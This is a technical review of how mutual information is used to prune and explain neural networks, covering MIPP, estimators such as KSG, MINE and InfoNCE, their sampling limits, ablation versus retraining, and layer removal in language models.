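No weighted sum of A and B helps to predict their XOR, so the best logistic predictor always gives a probability of ½. A logistic predictor given u can use u1 − 2u2, which equals the output, so its loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. The hidden layers add no Shannon information, but they put the information into a form that a simple predictor can use. The data processing inequality does not apply to usable information, which is an advantage when describing a network because much of what layers do is make information easier to read.

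### What MIPP's loss comparison measures

The predictors in MIPP's loss comparison all have the form a(Wx + b), so the comparison measures the information that predictors of that form can use, to the extent that retraining finds the best weights.

Westphal and colleagues cite a result that makes the distinction easy to miss. For discrete variables, the drop in cross-entropy loss (the average of −log p(y)) exactly equals the mutual information if the predictor gives the correct conditional probabilities. A single layer often cannot give these probabilities. In the XOR example, the logistic predictor's loss does not drop at all when it is given A and B, although the mutual information is one bit.

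The squared error that MIPP uses also fits the definition. Suppose every predictor outputs a Gaussian curve centred on its guess f(x), with a fixed variance σ² for each unit. Then

−ln p(y) = (y − f(x))²/2σ² + constant,

so a drop of D in the squared error provides D/2σ² nats of usable information. When the predictor of u can see h1 and h3, the error falls from 0.6875 to zero. This is 0.6875 nat if σ² is ½, but 68.75 nats if σ² is 0.005, even though u has an entropy of only 1.5 bits, or about one nat. Usable information in this sense is not a share of Shannon's information, and the number itself means little. The choice of σ² does not affect MIPP's decisions, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same factor.

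Several things improve with this change of quantity:

- The values are finite as long as the activations have finite variance.
- Adding a unit cannot reduce the best possible score, since the predictor can give it zero weight.
- Rescaling the units under test has no effect on the best score either, since the weights can compensate. Bins and noise do not allow this.
- A unit like s no longer counts as a full replacement for everything it encodes. The best straight-line prediction of A from s still has two-thirds of the squared error of a prediction from nothing, although s determines A exactly.

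The drawback is that "redundant" now means redundant for a certain family of predictors. Suppose the layer below u consists of h1, h3 and s, tested in that order. Testing with exact mutual information removes h1 and h3, because s determines u. A flexible predictor with its own hidden layers, like the one in the October 2024 version of MIPP, could reach the same result. A single retrained layer can also do without h1, since A = s − √2·h3. But its best squared error from s alone is 0.0143, so if the threshold is lower than that, the test keeps both h3 and s.

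A single-layer predictor makes sense for pruning because the smaller network will have a layer of exactly that shape. It is harder to justify for an explanation that should apply beyond the next layer. Even with the same network and images, whether h3 appears on the list depends on what the predictor can compute.

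## Estimators, their errors and their cost

Outside small examples, nobody knows the true distribution of a network's activations, so every method has to estimate mutual information from a limited number of images. The units a method keeps therefore depend partly on the estimator and on which images were sampled.

### Bins, neighbours and graphs

The simplest estimator is binning, which counts how many samples fall into each combination of bins and puts the resulting frequencies into the formula for mutual information. *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014) shows that this takes on the order of m² samples for two variables with m bins each. Even the best possible estimator would reduce this number only by a factor of about ln m.

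The fewer the samples, the more chance coincidences inflate the estimate of mutual information. Suppose two units are independent and each spreads its values evenly over 30 bins. Their true mutual information is zero, but with 2,000 images the binned estimate averages about 0.3 bits. The error is much larger for groups of units. Ten units with 30 bins each have about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so almost every image has a unique combination, and the group appears to determine any target completely, even an unrelated one.

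The Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator (KSG) uses distances between samples instead of fixed bins. For each sample, it

1. finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, measured in X and Y together;
2. counts how many samples are within that distance in X alone (nₓ) and in Y alone (n_y).

Davis and colleagues use a version that averages the following over all N samples, where ψ is the digamma function, a close relative of the logarithm:

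ψ(k) + ln N − ln(nₓ + 1) − ln(n_y + 1).

If X and Y are closely related, samples that are near each other in X are also near each other in Y, so the counts are small and the estimate is high. But the estimate cannot exceed ln N, so KSG underestimates very strong dependence. It also needs data with few dimensions, at most about 20 by the rule of thumb in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Splitting each of 20 variables into just two levels already gives about a million cells, and a hidden layer may have 512 units. KSG is therefore better suited to the links between pairs of units in Neural Information Flow (NIF) than to the next-layer criterion, which concerns whole layers.

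Davis and colleagues also used EDGE, which Noshad, Zeng and Hero published in 2019. It sorts the values of X and Y into buckets with a hash function that tends to put nearby values together. It then builds a graph that links each X bucket to the Y buckets with which it shares samples. If nᵢⱼ samples are in both X bucket i and Y bucket j, the basic estimate is

Σ (nᵢⱼ/N) ln [ N nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ nⱼ) ].

EDGE uses the binned formula with buckets in place of bins. It stores only the occupied buckets, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of samples. It combines several bucket widths to cancel part of the bias. Like binning, it works poorly in many dimensions because narrow buckets isolate every sample and wide ones merge samples that differ.

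Some pruning methods avoid this by assuming a shape for the distribution. Fan and colleagues fit the means and covariances of a Gaussian distribution by maximum likelihood. For 512 units, the covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries, and with fewer than 512 images the fitted matrix has a determinant of zero, so the formula is undefined. The Gaussian assumption misses some nonlinear dependence but can also make the estimate too high. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found a case where a similar estimate kept rising as they included more correlations.

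In a real network, it is hard to tell which estimator is right. *Large Language Model Pruning* (2024) compares its estimates with those from a standard smoothing rule, but acknowledges that there is no true value to check them against, so it compares the accuracy of the pruned models instead. Its own estimator did better on one dataset, about equally well on two others and sometimes worse on a fourth. Accuracy after pruning is only indirect evidence about an estimator, since retraining can make up for a poor choice of units.

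### Training a network to find a lower bound

MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, trains a network T, called a critic, which takes a pair (x, y) and returns a number. It relies on the inequality

I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[T(x,y)] − ln E_mixed[e^T(x,y)].

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs that combine x from one sample with y from another. Training adjusts the critic T to maximize the right-hand side, and the best T makes the two sides equal. A critic needs no bins or distances, so it can take whole layers as input.

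MINE's typical error comes from the exponential. A few rare pairs with a very high T can dominate the second average, and a sample that misses them gives an estimate that is too high. The estimates therefore vary a lot and are not strict lower bounds in practice. A variant called SMILE limits the size of T inside the exponential, which makes the estimates more stable but adds bias.

InfoNCE sets the critic a matching task instead. In a batch of K pairs, the critic has to pick out the y that belongs to each x:

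I(X;Y) ≥ E[ (1/K) Σᵢ ln ( e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ)) ) ].

The estimates vary less than MINE's, but the fraction cannot exceed K, so the estimate cannot exceed ln K, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. Suppose a layer shares 20 bits with the next layer and would share 15 without a certain unit. If both estimates reach the 7-bit ceiling, the unit appears redundant, although removing it loses 5 bits.

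*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that a low value of a lower bound does not establish that the mutual information is low. But pruning depends on this inference, because a unit can be removed only if it adds nothing. Subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't help, since the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### What N samples can establish

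Better critics cannot remove this difficulty entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number that is at most the true mutual information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. They prove that if N is at least 50, the number is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with 96% probability. For 2,000 samples the limit is 20.2 nats, or 29 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

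The proof constructs a simpler distribution that the samples cannot distinguish from the real one:

1. Mutual information never exceeds entropy, so a lower bound on the mutual information is also a lower bound on the entropy of X.
2. Take a distribution with very high entropy. Keep its kN² most likely values, for some constant k, and spread the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. The new distribution has at most 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).
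3. By the calculation behind the birthday paradox, N samples from either distribution are unlikely to contain any of the less likely values twice. The samples therefore show the same pattern of repeats in both cases.
4. The procedure has to return a low number for the new distribution. Since it usually cannot tell the two apart, it has to return a low number for the original as well.

A simpler argument applies to MINE's inequality. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of never occurring in N samples, yet it could dominate the exponential term. A reliable estimate must allow for that possibility, so it cannot exceed ln N. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) expresses the same limit as a required sample size that grows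 exponentially with the mutual information.

The theorem limits only guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimate that correctly assumes a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian, can still be accurate, and so can one without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating H(X) and H(X|Y) separately from prediction losses and subtracting them. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between the losses is not a bound on the mutual information.

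### Tests on high-dimensional data

Recent benchmarks suggest that an estimator's accuracy depends less on the number of dimensions than on how much information the variables share and how complicated their relationship is. Abdelaleem and colleagues passed ten pairs of related variables through random networks to produce two sets of 500 variables that shared 4 bits. InfoNCE and SMILE recovered this amount from only a few hundred samples. At 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near its ceiling of 7 bits, and SMILE overestimated substantially as the sample grew. A version of SMILE with randomness in the critic's internal representation stayed accurate.

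But when they spread the same 4 bits over 100 or 500 underlying pairs, even about 100,000 samples were not enough. Each pair carried so little information that the critic could not reliably detect it. Two adjacent layers may be closer to this case if hundreds of units each contribute a little.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tests estimators on pairs of real images with known mutual information. In one test, both images in a pair came from the same class, so the ten classes provided up to ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Another test controlled how the brightness of the two images was related. The table shows the errors in nats. One of the estimators, MINDE-C, uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators.

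| Data | True value | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST pixels, same class | 2.3 | too slow | 0.40 | too slow | 0.51 |
| MNIST pixels, related brightness | 5 | too slow | 2.30 | too slow | 0.93 |
| 16 features of CIFAR-10 images, same class | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 512 features of CIFAR-10 images, same class | 2.3 | too slow | 0.02 | 0.03 | failed |

The features came from a ResNet that Foresti and colleagues had trained on the images. Without these features, the neural lower bounds failed completely on CIFAR-10. The good results with 512 features look encouraging for pruning, since a layer may have 512 units, but the variables in that test shared only the class, which the ResNet had already made easy to read. Adjacent layers usually share much more than the 2.3 nats shared in that test.

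Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every setting. KSG and similar methods beat the neural lower bounds in low dimensions, especially when the mutual information was high. Diffusion-based estimators were more accurate at high values but needed more data. *InfoBridge* (2025) tested 20 to 160 dimensions with 100,000 training samples and found that MINE and InfoNCE also failed to estimate high values accurately.

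An inaccurate estimator can still be useful for pruning if it ranks the units correctly. *NMINE* (2026) compares KSG with a neural estimator of normalised mutual information in one to eight dimensions. Both became less accurate as dimensions were added, but the neural estimator's values rose with the true correlation even when they were too low. This may be enough for a ranking, but it is not enough for the next-layer criterion, which requires deciding whether a difference is zero.

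### Information as a fall in prediction error

Westphal and colleagues wanted speed and consistency more than accuracy, so they chose a measure from *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* by Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020). It is the drop in loss from knowing X, with the best possible predictors:

v(X) = min E[ℓ(c, Y)] − min E[ℓ(g(X), Y)].

Here ℓ is the loss function, c is a constant prediction and g is any function of X. With cross-entropy loss and a discrete Y, the two minimum losses are H(Y) and H(Y|X), so the drop in loss equals the mutual information.

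A trained predictor is rarely the best possible one, so on new data its cross-entropy exceeds H(Y|X) by the average divergence between its probabilities and the true ones. This usually makes the mutual information estimate too low. On the training data, memorisation can make it too high. When the test compares predictors with and without a unit, the difference in loss equals the information the unit adds, plus the excess loss of the predictor without it, minus the excess loss of the predictor with it. If the predictor without the unit trains better, the estimated information can be negative.

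MIPP uses squared error, which depends on the scale of the target. Suppose two units X1 and X2 each help to predict a different unit in the next layer, all four variables are jointly Gaussian, and the two pairs are independent of each other. For each pair, the reduction in squared error is the target's variance multiplied by the squared correlation ρ², while the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

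| | Variance of target | Correlation | Information | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 predicts Y1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.20 bits | 0.81 |
| X2 predicts Y2 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.21 bit | 25 |

X1 has almost six times as much information as X2, but X2 reduces the error about 31 times as much. MIPP's initial ranking compares units by information, so it would put these two in the wrong order. The threshold has the same problem. If the rest of Y1 and Y2 comes from other, independent units, removing X1 raises the loss from zero to 0.81, and removing X2 raises it to 25. Any threshold between these values removes X1 and keeps X2.

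Dividing each target by its standard deviation would fix the order here, because the reductions would become 0.81 and 0.25, but they would still not be amounts of information. For one Gaussian target, the information is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two losses, which gives ½ log₂(1/0.19) = 1.20 bits for X1 and ½ log₂(100/75) = 0.21 bits for X2. With several targets, the formula uses the determinants of the error covariance matrices, which account for correlations between the errors.

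A difference in loss equals the mutual information if the loss is −log p(y) and the predictor learns the correct variance as well as the correct mean. Squared error fixes the variance in advance. If the target has variance 1 and the correlation ρ is weak, half the reduction in squared error is close to the information in nats. At ρ = 0.5 the two are 0.125 and 0.144, but at ρ = 0.9 they are 0.405 and 0.830. These information values assume Gaussian variables, and ReLU activations are not Gaussian, since many are exactly zero.

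### The cost of testing every unit

Westphal and colleagues allow up to 100 epochs on 20 batches per unit, so a layer of 512 units needs up to

512 × 100 × 20 = 1,024,000

batch updates, and the initial ranking adds 51,200. For comparison, training a whole network on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, as they did, takes about 78,000 updates. MIPP's updates are cheaper because each one involves a single layer with activations already recorded, and early stopping can reduce their number considerably. But VGG16 has 4,224 filters in its convolutional layers, which raises the maximum to about 8.4 million updates.

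The October 2024 version needed fewer. With 150 steps per unit and five repeated estimates, 512 units would take 384,000 updates, plus the initial training of the predictors. (Its appendix mentions three predictors instead of five.)

NIF needs a separate estimate for each pair of units in adjacent layers, so its computation grows linearly with the number of layers and with the square of their width. Doubling the width of both layers therefore quadruples the number of estimates. MIPP runs only one test per unit, but each update involves all the weights between the layers. The same doubling gives it twice as many units to test and four times as many weights per update, so the maximum amount of arithmetic increases eightfold.

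### How units are wrongly kept or dropped

If the pruning batches are the same size as the training batches, MIPP uses 2,000 images for MNIST and 2,560 for CIFAR-10. Suppose a unit responds to only one image in 5,000 and outputs zero for the rest. A sample of 2,000 images has a 67% chance of containing no image that activates the unit. The unit would then look constant, and MIPP would remove it.

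A small sample can also make an essential unit look replaceable. A linear layer with 511 remaining inputs can fit chance patterns in 2,000 images well enough to recover about a quarter of the variance that a missing unit contributed, even if the other units have no information about it. The recovery disappears on new images. The published procedure doesn't mention a separate set of images for measuring the loss.

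Early stopping usually causes the opposite error, because it gives the other units less time to take over a redundant unit's role. Neural lower bounds also depend on when training stops. In experiments by Abdelaleem and colleagues, the estimate on the training data rose past the true value without levelling off, while the estimate on held-out data rose and then collapsed. They therefore stop training when the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate at that point.

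A positive threshold also favors units that MIPP tests late. Suppose a layer has ten independent units, and removing each one adds 1 to the loss. With a threshold of 3.5, MIPP removes the first three it tests and keeps the other seven, although all ten are equally important. The order comes from a ranking based on only five epochs of training, so small errors in that ranking can decide which three MIPP removes.

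In the October version, the errors depend on the confidence MIPP requires to keep a unit. If a useless unit's estimated contribution is equally likely to be positive or negative, the 50% setting keeps it half the time. Even at 95%, MIPP would keep about 26 of 512 useless units in a layer by chance. Reducing that expected number to 0.05 would require a significance level of about 0.0001 for each unit. With five repeats and normally distributed errors, a unit's average contribution would then have to be about 13 standard errors above zero, and many useful units would fail that test. If all five repeats use the same images, the variation between them also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of images.

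Wrong removals also accumulate. If 100 units are essential and each has a 1% chance of being wrongly removed, the chance that all of them are kept is only 37%.

### Repeat runs and null tests

One can measure some of these errors by adding units for which the correct pruning decision is known. A useful check for MIPP is to split a unit into two identical copies, each with the original outgoing weights halved. This leaves the network's output unchanged, and MIPP should remove exactly one copy. If it often keeps both, its retraining is too short or its threshold is too strict.

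One null test for estimators such as KSG and MINE is to shuffle a unit's activations across images. Shuffling preserves the range and frequency of the values but destroys any connection with the next layer, so the true mutual information between the two is zero. Repeating this for many units shows what scores arise by chance. To count as informative, an unshuffled unit should score clearly higher than the shuffled ones, after correcting for the number of units tested.

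One can find wrongly dropped units by measuring how well the surviving units reconstruct the next layer on new images. Repeating the selection with different images, then with different random seeds, would show which of the two causes more variation. The overlap between runs needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two runs that each keep 128 of 512 units at random share 32 on average, so an overlap of 40 would be weak evidence of a stable selection.

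Abdelaleem and colleagues check an estimate by dividing the data into two, three or more equal parts and repeating the estimate on each part. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extrapolate to an unlimited sample and report an error range. If the change is not linear, they treat the estimate as unreliable. On 16,384 pairs of noisy MNIST images that shared only the digit's class, this method gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3 bits.

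MNIST also provides a simple null test for pixel selection, because a correct selection never includes the black pixels at the edge. In the October version, Westphal and colleagues found that the pixels MIPP selected looked largely random, including some in the rightmost column and omitting some in the centre. The network still had high test accuracy with 75% of the pixels and 90% of the neurons removed, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the error.

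## Carrying information and being used

Even with perfect estimates, MIPP can select a unit that the network doesn't use. In the four-unit network, MIPP keeps h2 if it tests h1 first, although the network gets A from h1 and never uses h2.

The cause is the retraining. After MIPP masks a unit, the layer can adjust its weights, so the loss shows whether the remaining units could replace it. Ablation holds the unit at zero or some other value without changing the weights, so any change in the output shows that the network, as it stands, uses the unit. The table compares the two methods for the four-unit network, with all the other units present each time. The errors are squared errors in u, summed over u1 and u2.

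| Unit | Error after switching it off | Share of outputs wrong | Error after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.75 | half | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | none | 0 |
| h3 | 0.75 | half | 0.375 |
| h4 | 0 | none | 0 |

### Replaceable units and unused units

The best error after retraining without a unit cannot exceed the error from ablating it, because retraining could leave the weights as they were. So if retraining with all the other units present cannot bring the error down to zero, ablating the unit must also cause an error. The next layer therefore uses any unit that the others cannot replace, such as h3. It may or may not use a unit that the others can replace. For example, the network uses h1 and ignores h2 and h4, but all three have a zero in the last column.

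Even the inference about irreplaceable units holds for the original network only while all its other units are present. After removing h1, MIPP continues with a retrained layer that gets A from h2. Removing h2 now causes an error, so MIPP keeps it, but that error occurs in the retrained layer rather than in the original network.

Trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, but small weights cause the same problem. Suppose the next layer used 0.9·h1 + 0.1·h2 wherever it now uses h1. Its activations would not change, but switching off h1 would cause 81 times as much squared error in u as switching off h2. The exact test would still treat the two as interchangeable and keep whichever one it tested last.

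Ablation has its own blind spot. If the next layer read min(1, h1 + h2), either copy would be enough to pass on A, and switching off just one would change nothing. Both would look unused, although switching off both would lose A entirely. The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. With h1 held at 0, the four-unit network outputs B. With h1 held at its average of ½, it outputs ½ every time. (Activation patching uses the unit's value on a different input instead.)

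Running MIPP's loop without retraining would make its selections more relevant to the original network. In the four-unit network, this version keeps h1 and h3 in any order of testing. It also handles min(1, h1 + h2) correctly, because once one copy is gone, removing the other causes an error. Comparing this selection with the usual one would show which units MIPP had kept only as stand-ins. Skipping retraining would also make the loop much faster, since each test would need only one pass over the recorded activations.

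The distinction also matters outside toy examples. In the image classifiers that Safaai and colleagues studied, reconstructing a switched-off filter's output from other filters repaired much of the damage, so many filters were both in use and largely replaceable.

### When replaceability is the right question

For compression, it doesn't matter which copy is kept, because retraining lets the pruned network use h2 instead of h1. The selection then does show which neurons the pruned network relies on, and that may be the network people end up using.

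Replaceability is also the right test for claims about sufficiency, since "A and B together determine u" is true whichever unit the network gets A from. Similarly, if a bank wants to know whether a layer's activations reveal an applicant's sex, a unit that carries this information matters even if the network ignores it, because anyone with access to the activations could read the applicant's sex from them.

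Mutual information is a poor test of what a network depends on, especially at the input. Suppose a table lists the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a network reads only the Celsius column. MIPP could select the Fahrenheit column, which is sufficient because it carries the same information. But if the Celsius sensor broke, the network would fail, and the explanation would have identified the wrong column. The columns are interchangeable only while they agree, and people often want an explanation because the data are no longer normal.

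### Pixel maps before and after training

Westphal and colleagues used MIPP to select pixels for four networks, both after training and with random initial weights. They show three maps for each, with different shares of the pixels removed.

| Network and dataset | Removed, trained network | Removed, untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | 0.4%, 7.0%, 54.0% | 0.6%, 5.9%, 64.7% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.9%, 18.9%, 47.6% | 0.6%, 11.2%, 37.2% |
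| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 9.1%, 20.0%, 57.1% | 0.6%, 9.6%, 29.1% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 0.7%, 15.3%, 61.5% | 1.3%, 13.8%, 29.4% |

On MNIST, MIPP tended to select central pixels whether or not LeNet5 had been trained. Westphal and colleagues point out that earlier work also found the most informative MNIST pixels in the centre, with a slight bias to the right. But an untrained network has learned nothing about digits, so its map can only reflect the images, the architecture and the random weights. The agreement with earlier work is therefore mostly evidence about MNIST.

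On CIFAR-10, the selected pixels were spread very evenly after training, and less evenly before it. This is probably because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so each selected pixel can represent those around it. If so, the pattern shows how far apart pixels must be to stop being redundant, but is weak evidence of which parts of a photograph the network uses to recognise a cat.

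The mildest MNIST setting removed only 0.4% of the pixels from the trained network's input, or about three. An exact test would remove every edge pixel that is black in all the images, and there are many more than three of these. One possible reason for the difference is that image normalisation often gives black a nonzero value, so masking a black pixel changes it. A convolutional layer uses the same filters everywhere in the image, so it cannot easily correct for a change in one place.

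Westphal and colleagues also measured accuracy after removing pixels as well as units, and MIPP was again more accurate than the other pruning methods. They credit this to MIPP selecting pixels that suit the pruned network. The result is good evidence that the selected pixels are sufficient, but it does not show that the original network relied on them.

### Randomising the weights

Comparing maps from trained and untrained networks is an established test for other explanation methods. If a map looks the same after the network's weights are randomised, it cannot be showing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals, barely changed when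 the upper layers were random, while maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change.

MIPP's MNIST maps look bad by this standard, but later work gives reasons to be cautious about the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task can confound it. If the informative part of every image is in the same place, even a method that responds to the network will give similar maps for different networks. Binder and colleagues (2023) add that randomising the upper layers preserves strong activations from the lower layers. These activations still tend to contribute a lot to the output, so the maps should change only to a limited extent.

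The first objection applies directly to MNIST, because the pixels at the edges of the images are always black. No network can use them to tell two digits apart, so a correct method should drop them whatever the weights are. The maps need to show whether training changes which of the varying pixels MIPP selects, and the published ones are not well suited to this. The sparsest LeNet5 maps keep about 361 pixels for the trained network and 277 for the untrained one. If MIPP had picked both sets at random from a central square of 20 × 20 pixels, they would share about 250 pixels, or 90% of the smaller set, so two unrelated selections could look almost identical. A better comparison would keep the same number of pixels in both maps, use far fewer of them, and report the overlap relative to chance.

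The deformed digits better separate what varies from what matters, because the deformations are unrelated to which digit an image shows. Westphal and colleagues kept each image's deformation fixed through training, pruning and retraining. The deformations made MIPP worse at pruning the untrained network but not the trained one.

This is the best evidence from the MIPP experiments that training affects the selections, but it is indirect because it comes from accuracy after retraining rather than from the selections themselves. Pixel maps for the deformed digits would be more informative. If MIPP reflects what the network has learned, the untrained network's map should spread more than the trained network's to cover the extra variation.

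### Switching off units in order of information

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) tested directly whether units that carry more information matter more to the unchanged network. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10 they used four hidden layers, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 units. They averaged their results over 50 networks for each of the first two datasets and 35 for CIFAR-10.

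They reduced each activation to one bit, which for a ReLU unit records whether the unit is active, and calculated three scores from held-out images:

- the entropy of the bit;
- its mutual information with the correct class;
- its selectivity, which is the largest divergence between the bit's distribution for any one class and its overall distribution.

They then set more and more units to zero in order of score, without retraining, and measured the error on test images. They removed units cumulatively because these networks were so redundant that losing a single unit usually made no difference.

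When all the units in an MNIST network were ranked together, removing those with the least information about the class did more damage than removing units at random. The effect was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in those trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Morcos and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2018 and concluded that such scores are a poor guide to a unit's importance.

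But units in the first layer had much less information about the class than those in the second. They detected general features, which the second layer combined into class-specific ones. Removing the lowest-scoring units therefore destroyed the first layer and left the second with nothing to combine. When Amjad and colleagues ranked the units within each layer separately, the relationship reversed. In ReLU networks, removing the least informative units generally did less damage than random removal, and removing the most informative did more. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

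MIPP also compares units only within a layer, so it avoids this mistake. But even within layers, the evidence that information is a sign of use is limited. The relationship between the two was weak in networks with sigmoid activations or batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. In the ReLU networks, part of the relationship comes from an easy distinction between active and inactive units. Only about 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks were active. Removing them left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had almost no effect.

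The scores were less helpful for choosing among active units, because a high score did not show whether the network needed a particular unit. In the fourth hidden layer, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring units before the network lost its ability to classify images, yet 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy.

### Following a message through a network

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they try to trace information through the brain. For example, does information about a hand tool pass through the motor cortex before a person recognises the tool? Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, wanted a definition of information flow that could answer such questions. They call the quantity of interest the message, M, and model the brain as a set of nodes that send signals to each other at discrete times.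 A connection carries information about M if its signal X satisfies

I(M; X | S) > 0

for some set S of other signals sent at the same time.

The definition includes the set S because of cases like XOR. Suppose a node sends a random bit Z along one connection and M XOR Z along another. Under a definition based on single signals, neither connection would carry information about M, yet M would reappear when a later node combined them. Under the conditional definition, both connections carry information about M, and Venkatesh and colleagues prove that an unbroken path always runs from the input to any output that depends on M.

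They chose a definition that needs only recordings because one based on interventions would require the ability to change the system. That is a good reason in neuroscience but a much weaker one for artificial networks, where anyone with the weights can switch off any unit. Recordings alone also cannot show that the four-unit network ignores h2.

Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) use a unit like h2, with no outgoing weights, to show that information flow does not imply an effect. They also describe a unit that has an effect but no information about the message. Suppose the message M is a fair coin flip, W is independently 0 or −2 with equal probability, and the output is relu(M + W). W acts as a gate, so the output equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2. W has no information about M, whatever else one knows, but holding W at 0 raises the output's information about M from 0.31 bit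 to 1 bit.

The next-layer criterion handles this example correctly, because M alone does not determine the next activation. A score based on information about the label, like the one Amjad and colleagues used, can miss such a gate. MIPP therefore benefits here from using the next layer as its target, although this does not help with copies like h2.

### Using information to choose interventions

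Venkatesh and colleagues then tested how well information flow predicts the effects of interventions in practice. They trained networks on biased data and measured how much information each unit had about the correct label and about a protected attribute such as sex. They estimated this by training a classifier to predict the label or the attribute from the activations. If both values of the attribute are equally common and the classifier's accuracy is a, the activations have at least 1 − H(a) bits of information about the attribute, where H(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. For example, an accuracy of 80% means the activations have at least 0.28 bits.

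Researchers gradually reduced the weights of the units or links that carried the most information about the attribute relative to the label. In small networks trained on synthetic data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by only 2. As a control, they did the same to the parts that carried the most information about the label relative to the attribute. Accuracy held steady at first and then fell, while bias rose. The control makes the result much more convincing, because any damage to a network might reduce bias by making its output less informative.

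The same approach worked on 10,600 records from a US census dataset, chosen so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes. Weakening whole units worked better than weakening individual links. A larger network trained on four MNIST digits showed a similar pattern, but Venkatesh and colleagues had to weaken more of it.

These results support using information to narrow down candidates, as Venkatesh and colleagues suggest neuroscientists do before confirming the effect with stimulation. The intervention is still needed, because the scores for single links predicted its effects poorly in the MNIST network. Part of the scores' success may also come from multiplying by the weights, a step Venkatesh and colleagues call heuristic. Multiplying by them rules out h2 only because h2 has no outgoing weights. If h2 fed a third unit in the next layer that the output ignored,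 its link to that unit would get a high score again.

*On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) tries another remedy, intervening on the network by feeding it highly random inputs. It uses histograms to estimate the mutual information between each unit and the units that feed it. A unit's score is the sum of these estimates over its remaining incoming connections, and the method prunes the lowest-scoring units.

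Random inputs remove correlations that come from the data. For example, if C always equalled A in the training data, h4 would appear to carry A, but sampling A and C independently would remove that correlation. Random inputs cannot separate h1 from h2, because the network computes both from A. The score also measures only the information a unit receives. Each of the four hidden units copies one input, so all four would score one bit, including the two that the network ignores.

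### Layers that language models do better without

A network can also use a part that harms its performance. TALE, the method in *TELL-TALE*, removes layers from a language model one at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy on a validation set. It does not retrain the model, so it is a form of ablation. On a set of harder school maths problems, removing only the third layer raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 39% to 59%.

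*TELL-TALE* offers the explanation that the removed layers were bottlenecks that discarded information about the correct answer. But the paper also contains evidence against a simple version of this idea. TALE removed only some of the layers where this information dropped, and removing all of them gave very poor results. Its estimates of this information are also hard to interpret, because the main text attributes them to MINE and the appendix to a trained classifier.

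Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on TALE, go further and reject the explanation in *TAPIOCA*. They report that TALE removed layers that increased mutual information as well as layers that reduced it, so a layer's effect on mutual information does not explain why TALE removes that layer.

They argue instead that removing layers helps with inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Each layer makes a useful adjustment on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones some layers push the activations unusually far apart or close together. Removing those layers brings the distances closer to normal.

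The clearest evidence that a layer can help on some inputs and hurt on others comes from a 12-layer transformer trained to predict values of linear functions, f(x) = ax + b, from examples in its prompt. During training, a and b were always between −1 and 1. TALE found no layer worth removing for functions in this range. When the range was −2 to 2, removing one layer reduced the mean squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344, but on the original range the pruned model's error was almost 1,500 times that of the full model.

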